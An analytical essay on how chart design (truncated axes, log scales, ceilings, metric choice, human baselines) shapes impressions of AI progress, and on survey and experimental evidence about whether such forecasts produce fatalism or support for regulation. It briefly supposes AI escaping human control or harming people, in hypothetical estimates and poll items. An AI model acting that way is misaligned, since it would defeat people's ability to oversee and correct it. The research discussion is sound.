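In 2015, Anshul Vikram Pandey and colleagues at New York University tested several common chart distortions. Ezera (2016), writing for the charting company Infogram, reports that they showed 330 people charts that exaggerated or reversed a message, and that both types caused large misreadings. One distortion, a bar chart with a truncated axis, made people rate the same difference as greater.

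Many guides allow truncated axes in line charts, on the grounds that a line shows values by position and a bar shows them by length. In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) tested whether truncation affects readers differently in the two chart types. They showed 40 people 48 charts each, half with bars and half with lines. Each chart showed two or three values with no stated subject, on an axis starting at 0, 25 or 50 per cent. People rated how different the values were, or how quickly they were changing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Starting at 25 instead of 0 enlarges the drawn difference between values by only a third, but it raised ratings by 0.36 points. Starting at 50 raised them further. Lines and bars produced similar ratings at every starting point.

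Nearly half of the participants mentioned the altered axes in their comments afterwards, so the effect was not simply due to people failing to notice them. A second experiment, with 32 people, tested bar charts with a visible break in the axis and bars, and others with bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design reliably lowered ratings, but the differences between designs only just missed statistical significance, and a larger study might have found a modest effect. In a third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. They estimated the change about equally well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as larger when more of the axis was missing.

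This helps to explain why *To Cut or Not* (Long and Kay, 2024) found that truncation had little or no effect on how well people compared bars or estimated the differences between them. People can read the numbers correctly and still come away with an exaggerated impression. In Driessen and colleagues' experiment with the bird population, however, the truncated axis did inflate numerical estimates. Accuracy may depend on whether people have a reason to look at the labels.

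Teaching people how truncated axes mislead does not remove the effect. Across the five studies in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019), 83.5 per cent of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. If truncation had no effect, only about half would have done so by chance. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it, and people with higher graph literacy were no less susceptible. PhD students in quantitative fields were also misled, though without a warning they were slightly more resistant than PhD students in the humanities. Showing people the full axis as well may work better than a warning. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) found that this reduced the exaggeration, but only when people saw the full view second.

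These experiments mostly measured how large a difference looked. The ratings in Correll and colleagues' study had no right answer, and the charts had no subject matter, so people had little to go on except the picture. Someone looking at a chart of a familiar danger has other things to consider. Still, Correll and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Charles Berger in which people found trends more threatening when the line was steeper. The later Covid-19 results on weekly and cumulative deaths fit that finding.

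### When zero hides the change

Starting an axis at zero can also mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart tweeted by the magazine *National Review* that plotted average global temperature on an axis starting at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which made the warming almost invisible. Zero degrees Fahrenheit is an arbitrary point, and a change of one or two degrees in the global average matters a great deal, so the empty space below the line added no useful context.

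In *Graph Construction*, Witt describes the choice of axis range as a trade-off, because every effect looks big on an axis that barely extends beyond the data and small on one that covers the full possible range. According to Correll and colleagues, Witt's participants classified effects most accurately when the axis spanned about 1.5 standard deviations. That rule suits psychology experiments, where researchers have conventions for what counts as a small or large effect, but AI has no such convention. A two-point gain on a test could be trivial or could make a product usable for the first time.

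Chart makers also choose where the axis ends, and leaving room for a projection flattens the existing points. Correll and colleagues cite research by William Cleveland and others in which people saw a stronger correlation in a scatterplot when the axes extended well beyond the data. Extra space could therefore make past progress look more regular as well as flatter.

A log axis has no zero, so the designer always chooses the lower limit. A tenfold increase takes up half the height of a chart that covers two powers of ten and a sixth of one that covers six. The truncation experiments used linear axes, but changing the range of a log axis changes the steepness of the line just as much.

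### Faulty charts from AI launches

The best-known faulty charts in AI had several bars whose heights did not match their labels. OpenAI showed them in August 2025, in the livestream that introduced GPT-5. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that a bar for 69.1 per cent was as tall as one for 30.8 per cent, and shorter than one for 52.8 per cent. On a chart about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. Truncation cannot produce these errors, because it exaggerates the differences between bars without changing their order.

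The first chart showed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. GPT-5 scored 52.8 per cent without extended reasoning, and o3, an older OpenAI model, scored 69.1 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have concluded that GPT-5 beat o3 even without extended reasoning. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, chief executive Sam Altman said that one slide had correct numbers but wrong bars, and another had wrong numbers. OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. The printed labels made these mistakes easy to spot, but a truncated axis is harder to notice because every bar matches the scale beside it.

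The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, wrote *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) the week after the launch. It lists truncated axes, missing error bars and selective reporting among the common faults in AI companies' charts, but does not count how often they occur. Truncated axes and missing error bars make each other worse. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 75 per cent has a margin of error of nearly four points either way from the choice of tasks alone. The margin on a difference between two models can be smaller, because both attempt the same tasks. But an axis running from 70 to 80 makes a two-point gap fill a fifth of the chart's height, and without error bars the reader cannot tell whether the gap is more than noise.

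### Scores that run out of room

Even a full axis from 0 to 100 can make progress appear to stop, because a percentage score cannot go above 100. Suppose a model's accuracy on each step of a job rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that the job has 100 steps, that mistakes occur independently, and that one mistake ruins the job.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Jobs completed without a mistake |
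|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 100 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 9 | 10 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |

The two improvements each cut mistakes tenfold, and the second makes the model reliable enough for most jobs. On an accuracy chart, however, the second is a tenth as tall as the first and looks like a plateau. A chart of the error rate on a log axis would show two equal steps down, and steady tenfold cuts would continue as a straight line.

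The accuracy chart gives the right impression when each mistake does the same amount of harm and affects nothing else. In that case, the first improvement prevents 90 mistakes per 1,000 and the second prevents nine, so the flattening curve shows that most of the benefit came early. The error chart suits long chains of steps and cases where a single failure is disastrous.

A log chart of error rates also has practical limits. On a test with 500 questions, 99 per cent accuracy means five wrong answers and 99.9 per cent means none or one, so a handful of questions would determine a large part of the line. If the answer key is wrong on one question in 100, even a perfect model will have an error rate of about 1 per cent. The line will then flatten at that level, and readers may mistake this flaw in the test for a limit on AI.

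Many tests are now close to such a limit. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 text-based tests that major AI developers use in their technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29. It calls a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest achievable. A flat line near that ceiling is almost useless for judging whether AI is still improving. In stagnation, by contrast, the models have similar scores but still have room to improve, so the line may start rising again after a technical advance.

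### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, described abilities that appeared only in larger models. On its charts, performance at tasks such as arithmetic stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. The finding worried some researchers because it implied that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning.

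Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the 100-step job. Suppose six models, each ten times as large as the one before, have to produce a ten-digit answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

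| Model | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

The share of correct digits rises almost in a straight line, while the share of correct answers is close to zero for three models and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would probably get every question wrong, so a reader would see no progress.

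Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Scores for exactly correct sums jumped, while a measure of how many characters separated each answer from the correct one improved smoothly. With larger tests, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for choosing the right option.

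Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that people often care about exact answers. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, and a program that almost works may be useless. For someone asking when AI will be able to do a job, the jump is real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. The partial-credit chart shows earlier that an ability is developing, but it does not show when the ability will be good enough to matter.

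Later work found that the choice of metric does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with smoother metrics. Another 2024 paper, by Schaeffer and other colleagues, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A smooth metric can therefore show some sudden jumps as gradual rises, but researchers cannot assume that every ability has such a metric, or that they will know in advance which one to plot.

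### An index without a natural unit

Combining many tests avoids the ceiling of any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. METR's chart of Anthropic's models used an internal version of this index. The index treats a model's score on a test as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model scores 73 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three. Equal steps in capability produce smaller and smaller gains near the ceiling, so the index can keep rising steadily while individual scores flatten.

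On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The index's zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Fahrenheit scale, so these scores do not mean that the newer model is 29 per cent more capable. An early version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and a later version gave it 150, only because the scale had changed. A chart of the index can therefore start at 0 or at 120 and be equally accurate. On an axis from 0 to 165, progress between the two models would run from about three-quarters of the way up to nearly the top, while on one from 120 to 165 it would appear as a steep climb from near the bottom.

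The spacing between scores is also partly a convention. The formula assumes a particular S-shaped curve for every test, and a different curve could fit the same results about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. The ranking of the models would hardly change. Suppose four successive models score 130, 140, 150 and 160, and their usefulness at some job is 1, 2, 4 and 8. The index would show linear progress and a chart of usefulness would show exponential growth, although both put the models in the same order. Test scores alone are not enough to decide which chart better represents AI progress.

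*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises people who look for speed-ups and turning points in benchmark scores, on the grounds that slopes mean little unless the scores have natural units, and most do not. The criticism is strongest against claims such as "progress has doubled", which depend on the spacing of the scale, and weaker against the claim that newer models are better, which depends only on the order of the scores. It applies moderately to a bend in the line, which is good evidence that performance on the tests changed, but the mix of tests may have changed too. Many tests introduced since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are particular strengths of reasoning models, so some of the acceleration that the index shows from that year could come from the new tests.

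Some alternatives, such as METR's time horizon, have a natural unit (working time) but measure something narrower than general capability. Others, such as training loss, are precise but hard to translate into what a model can do.

### Which humans set the human level

Charts often add a horizontal line for human performance, which seems to give meaning to an abstract score. A widely reproduced chart from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) sets the first AI result on each test at minus one and human performance at zero, so the lines for handwriting, speech, images and reading all climb towards the same level. This rescaling lets readers compare very different tests at a glance, but it makes the slope of each line depend on how badly the first system did and which people took the test.

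On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, the date when AI overtook humans differs by two years depending on which of two people it is compared with. Olga Russakovsky, Jia Deng and colleagues (2015) reported results for two human annotators, who could give five guesses per image. One practised on 500 images and then had an error rate of 5.1 per cent on 1,500 others. The second practised on 100 and had an error rate of 12.0 per cent on a smaller sample. The winning AI system in 2013 already beat the second person, with an error rate of 11.7 per cent. But 5.1 per cent became the usual benchmark, and Microsoft researchers announced in 2015 that they had surpassed human-level performance, with an error rate of 4.94 per cent.

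The gap can be much wider when a test requires specialist knowledge. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Online workers without special training scored 34.5 per cent, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8 per cent. They based the expert figure on the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where they had the data, and made an educated guess for the other subjects. The figure also assumes a different expert for each subject, so no single person could match it. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, which put it comfortably above the line for untrained workers but less than halfway to the line for experts.

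## From an expected future to fatalism or support for action

A trend line that has passed one human benchmark and is approaching the next can lead people to believe that AI will soon overtake experts. Some may then want governments to intervene, while others may decide that intervening is pointless. Their response depends partly on how they interpret the line.

### Likely, soon, inevitable and beyond our influence

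The table sets out four beliefs that someone might hold about AI overtaking human experts, with a question that could measure each.

| Belief | Question that would measure it | What a person who holds it can still think |
|---|---|---|
| It is likely | What is the chance that it will happen? | Governments could prevent it |
| It will be soon | In what year will it happen? | A pause would push the date back |
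| It is inevitable | Would it happen even if governments tried to stop it? | Good rules could make the result safer |
| It is beyond our influence | Could anything people do change whether it happens? | It may never happen |

The last belief is fatalism, which people can hold without expecting the outcome. For example, someone can think a large asteroid is unlikely to hit the Earth this century but believe nobody could stop one.

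A person's forecast does not show whether they think action could change the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of AI escaping human control at 78 per cent. Ana thinks the chance is 90 per cent if governments do nothing and 30 per cent if they agree on strict rules, and she puts the chance of agreement at 20 per cent. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. Ben thinks the chance is 78 per cent whatever governments do. Only Ana has a reason to campaign for strict rules, because she thinks they would cut the risk by 60 points. Yet she and Ben would give the same answer to a survey question about the overall chance.

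Most surveys about AI ask about likelihood, timing or risk. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 1,100 people rate statements about AI in ten years' time by how much they expected them and how risky they found them. On scales with a midpoint of zero, AI that humans can no longer control averaged 18 per cent for expectation and 57 per cent for risk. AI that destroys humanity averaged −20 per cent for expectation and 42 per cent for risk, so on the whole people did not expect it but still considered it a serious risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate questions on risk, support for regulation and how predictable AI's consequences are. Predictability does not measure control either, since people can prevent neither eclipses, which are easy to predict, nor storms, which are hard to predict.

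Researchers sometimes use "inevitable" for an outcome that people only expect. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It found that 75 per cent thought companies would develop AI as capable as human experts, while 15 per cent thought something would prevent it. For AI far beyond human ability, the figures were 67 and 23 per cent. The summary refers to "the perceived inevitability of development", but respondents only chose the outcome they expected. Someone like Ana, who thinks governments could stop it and probably won't, would have given the same answer as Ben. Respondents also read beforehand that several large companies were working on such systems, which may have raised the share who expected development.

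### Reasons to expect acceptance, resignation or urgency

One line of research predicts that people will come to accept whatever they expect to happen. Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, the psychologists Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave Democrats, Republicans and people with no party different forecasts of the result, then asked them how desirable a Bush or a Gore presidency would be. When the forecast gave a candidate a better chance, supporters of both parties rated his presidency as more desirable, including those who opposed him, but people without a party did not. In their 2002 paper, *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, the researchers concluded that people rationalise a likely outcome only when they have a stake in it.

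Later work suggests that a high probability may not be enough to make people rationalise an outcome. For *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin compared attitudes just before and just after changes that everybody knew were coming. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force, and Americans viewed Donald Trump more favourably once he had taken office. Since both events were already practically certain, people must have done much of the rationalising only after they happened.

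A small chance of avoiding an outcome may even turn people against it. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons had people read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the limits would definitely take effect viewed them more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who read that the limits would probably take effect viewed them less favourably. If AI charts work the same way, people could oppose powerful AI when a chart makes it look very likely, but accept it when a chart makes it look inevitable.

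Research on frightening health messages gives a different reason to expect passivity. In the model the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is. If they find it serious, they ask whether a remedy exists and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes deal with the danger, while the rest deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. On this account, a steep AI chart would raise support for action among people who can think of something that would work, and could lower it among everyone else.

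The third possibility, which campaigners usually count on, is that people will demand action when a danger looks close. It draws on construal level theory, the idea that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. On this theory, a forecast for 2030 should worry people more than the same forecast for 2060.

Each of the three could be true of different people. Acceptance and resignation would both reduce demand for new rules, but only acceptance would also improve how people feel about AI.

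### Experiments with climate messages

Climate researchers have tested these ideas for longer, and some of their experiments directly varied people's sense of control. In *Climate change helplessness and the (de)moralization of individual energy behavior* (2017), Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum gave people different information about whether individual actions, such as turning down the heating, affect climate change. People who read that their actions had no meaningful effect saw saving energy as less of a moral matter and had weaker intentions to do it. In a further experiment, people given that message also reported using more energy a week later. The threat was the same for everyone, so the message about control must have caused the difference.

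Fear without a remedy seems to do less damage than Witte's model implies. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do what was recommended and that it would help, but the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Most of the experiments were about health, where the remedy is often something a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated.

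Good news can also weaken motivation. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, compared optimistic and pessimistic messages about progress in reducing carbon emissions. People who read the optimistic message were less motivated to act, apparently because they felt less at risk and less distressed. A message that a problem is already shrinking differs from one that people could shrink it, although both sound hopeful.

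*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest test, compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. An exercise that made climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but only by 2.3 per cent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. Gloomy information made people 12.1 per cent more willing to share a message about climate change. No intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. A single message can evidently stir people without changing what they are prepared to do or support, much as a single Covid-19 chart did little to change policy support.

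Expecting people not to do enough is different from believing that nothing they do can help. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Marlon and colleagues found that Americans who doubted that humanity was doing enough tended to support climate policies more, while those who doubted that humans could affect the climate at all tended to support them less. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike climate policies may find it convenient to think that humans can't affect the climate. Still, it matches the difference between Ana, who expects governments to fail, and Ben, who thinks it makes no difference whether they try.

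The climate results support the part of Witte's model about control more than the part about fear. Making a threat look larger or closer rarely causes resignation by itself, but telling people that their actions are useless does make them less willing to act. An AI chart doesn't tell people this, so it could cause fatalism only if they inferred from the line that nothing would change it.

### Dates for job losses

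In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasting nearer dates for job losses from AI makes people more worried about AI and more willing to support government action. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, which put job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts cited experts who predicted that AI could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and answered questions on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

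Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, people who had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences.

UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable. Chance may also explain why only that forecast had a significant effect, since one group can differ significantly from the control group and another not, even when the two barely differ from each other. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation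 between any two groups, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when a forecast of mass automation by 2026 was easy to dismiss. A chart might make a near date more convincing by showing the progress the forecast is based on. But people tend to extend trends less steeply than the data suggest, so they might discount a chart's dashed projection line just as they apparently discounted the experts.

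The results are evidence against the idea that urgency alone creates demand for policy. They do not show that people became fatalistic, because fatalism should have lowered policy support below the control group's. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone could prevent the job losses.

### Stories of catastrophe and decline

Statements about AI can change people's policy views when they describe consequences and remedies. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, and others read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs and promised policies to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher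 productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two and described the future as uncertain.

In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So a pessimistic prediction did not reduce support for intervention, at least when it came with a promise of help. Every statement contained both a prediction and a promise, so their effects cannot be separated.

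The statements did not lead to more action. About 45 per cent of the control group were willing to sign a petition on the subject. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced this share by about 3 percentage points, and reading the pessimistic one did not raise it. Only around 3 per cent of all participants actually signed a petition online. This resembles the climate results, where people changed their opinions more readily than they made an effort.

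*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested warnings of catastrophe in three experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about threats to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

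The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

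To measure capability, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. This wording mixes what AI could do with what it will do. A person might think AI could cause a catastrophe but expect governments to prevent it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after their first experiment and added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The likelihood question still combines "likely" with "soon", and none of the three questions covers whether anyone could prevent the outcome. The first two experiments also included questions about petitions or AI policy, but the article focuses on whether existential warnings distract from present harms and does not report those results.

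### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A longer and more personal argument may have more effect than headlines. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 of the about 180 people present, those whose surveys from before and after the event could be matched.

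The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60 per cent bracket to the 60–80 per cent bracket. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same bracket both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

| How much people had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
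|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Without a control group, we can't know how much of this rise was due to the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and some people change their answers whenever they are asked twice. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their average estimate beforehand was three times the 16.2 per cent average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The difference between newcomers and experts is more informative than the overall rise, because answering twice would not obviously affect newcomers more. But newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree, and there were only ten experts.

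Higher estimates did not come with resignation. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 per cent before the event to 85 per cent afterwards. However, respondents were estimating the risk on the assumption that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone could answer 95 per cent and still believe that a treaty would remove most of the danger. Ana would have answered with her figure of 90, not her overall 78. The answers are useful for judging whether to act, because they show how dangerous people think AI is if nobody does, but they cannot show whether people are fatalistic.

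### What polls show about slowing and controlling AI

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Pew survey that February, 63 per cent thought it was developing too fast (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew also offered "not sure", which 16 per cent chose, and only 19 per cent thought the pace was about right.

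The main finding of CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was that slowing AI is more popular than stopping it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules.

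People can want AI to slow down without believing that it will be possible. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. But in a Fox News poll that January, only 36 per cent were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure was 39 per cent in 2023, though the three-point fall could be sampling error. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main party on AI.

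People with low confidence in the government may think politicians are unwilling or incompetent, which is compatible with voting for better ones, or they may think the technology is beyond anyone's control. The published questions are mostly about what should or will happen, and seldom about whether anybody could change it.

Two of the people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed came closer to answering that question. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, in New Mexico, compared AI to a ball that keeps rolling after someone pushes it, and added that "the speed doesn't really bother me". Both see AI progress as continuing on its own, but he sounds resigned and she sounds at ease. An interview cannot show whether she has rationalised the outcome or never disliked it.

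Across the population, expecting advanced AI goes along with wanting rules for it. Nearly three-quarters of the people in the Future of Life Institute survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. Of those who scored high on a test of knowledge about current AI, 86 per cent expected AI as capable as human experts, compared with 59 per cent of low scorers. The high scorers were also more in favour of strong regulation. If expecting the technology usually led to fatalism, they should have been less in favour of it. But knowledge may affect both answers, and the survey cannot show what would happen if a chart raised one person's expectations.

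The levels of support are probably too high as well, because people rated each approach separately and could agree with conflicting ones. Among respondents who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

Support for restricting AI may depend on trust as much as on fear. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier or trusted the government more gave more support to slowing AI development and to banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies gave less. Trust in the government resembles the second step in Witte's model, the judgement that a remedy would work. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a statistical model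 to estimate that people who find current rules too lax have a 59.8 per cent chance of being strongly concerned that AI will become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 per cent for people who find the rules appropriate. A survey taken at a single time cannot show whether fear leads people to want stricter rules or seeing weak rules makes them afraid.

Some people are already acting, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported in May that public hostility was beginning to slow the industry. In early 2026, 49 per cent of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). People who feel powerless over AI in general may still feel able to influence a data centre, because a local building project has a planning meeting and a council that can vote against it.

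### Two readings of a straight line

No published experiment appears to have shown members of the public the same AI data on different axes and then asked how worried they were, or whether anyone could change the trend. The experiments on AI used written forecasts, headlines, political statements and a live talk. Bottan and Preuss (2026) of Cornell University registered a trial called *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos and then measure their views on subjects including AI regulation. One video was about technology replacing workers, one was about technology making workers more productive, and one was about an unrelated economics topic. The public part of the registration describes no trend charts, so the trial does not seem to fill the gap, though some of the entry is hidden.

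The closest existing work may be an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), which Battiston and colleagues describe. Workers watched a video of a language model doing the task they did most often. The video affected their support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A demonstration shows people what AI can do now, while a trend chart also shows the direction of change. People could interpret a straight line on a log axis in two quite different ways.

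Readers could see a straight line on a log axis as mild and manageable. The line climbs at a constant angle, with no sudden rise at the end, so there seems to be time to adapt. Ryan and Evers' Covid-19 results only partly support this interpretation, because straight lines on log axes made growth look slower but made the virus seem hardly less dangerous.

A reader could instead see the trend as a law of nature that no decision will alter, if the points have stayed close to one line for years through changes of company, technique and government. That reader might forecast rapid progress with great confidence and see regulation as useless. The Covid-19 experiments measured people's views on growth, danger and policy, but none measured the comparable belief that the epidemic was uncontrollable.

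A log chart could reduce support for regulation either by reassuring readers that the government does not need to act or by convincing them that it cannot. An experiment that measured only policy support could not distinguish these effects. Other readers might take the trend's regularity as a reason to act early, because it makes the danger easier to foresee. If a log chart had all three effects on different people, average support might not change.

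In public arguments about AI, the same sense of momentum can support opposite conclusions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They argue that narratives from all three camps present AI's path as predetermined and so narrow the choice of policies. Their evidence is more mixed, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts disaster if development continues but calls for an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate it, and the Distributed AI Research Institute holds that communities can reject harmful systems. The analysis covers only one text from each camp and does not measure what readers came to believe.

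A straight line on a chart is weak evidence that the trend cannot be stopped. It records what happened while companies were increasing their investment and few governments were trying to slow them, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if that changed. Production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer grew for much of the twentieth century, and a chart drawn in 1986 would have given no sign that it was about to fall. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and production then fell almost to nothing.

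## The METR time-horizon chart

The straight line on METR's chart has influenced arguments about AI more than any other. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that commentators have compared it to Moore's law and to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. They add that it helped build support for slowing AI development before the idea became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. Each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate, however, unlike the carbon dioxide measurements plotted on the Keeling Curve.

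### From timed experts to a doubling time

METR uses tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no usable human time for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

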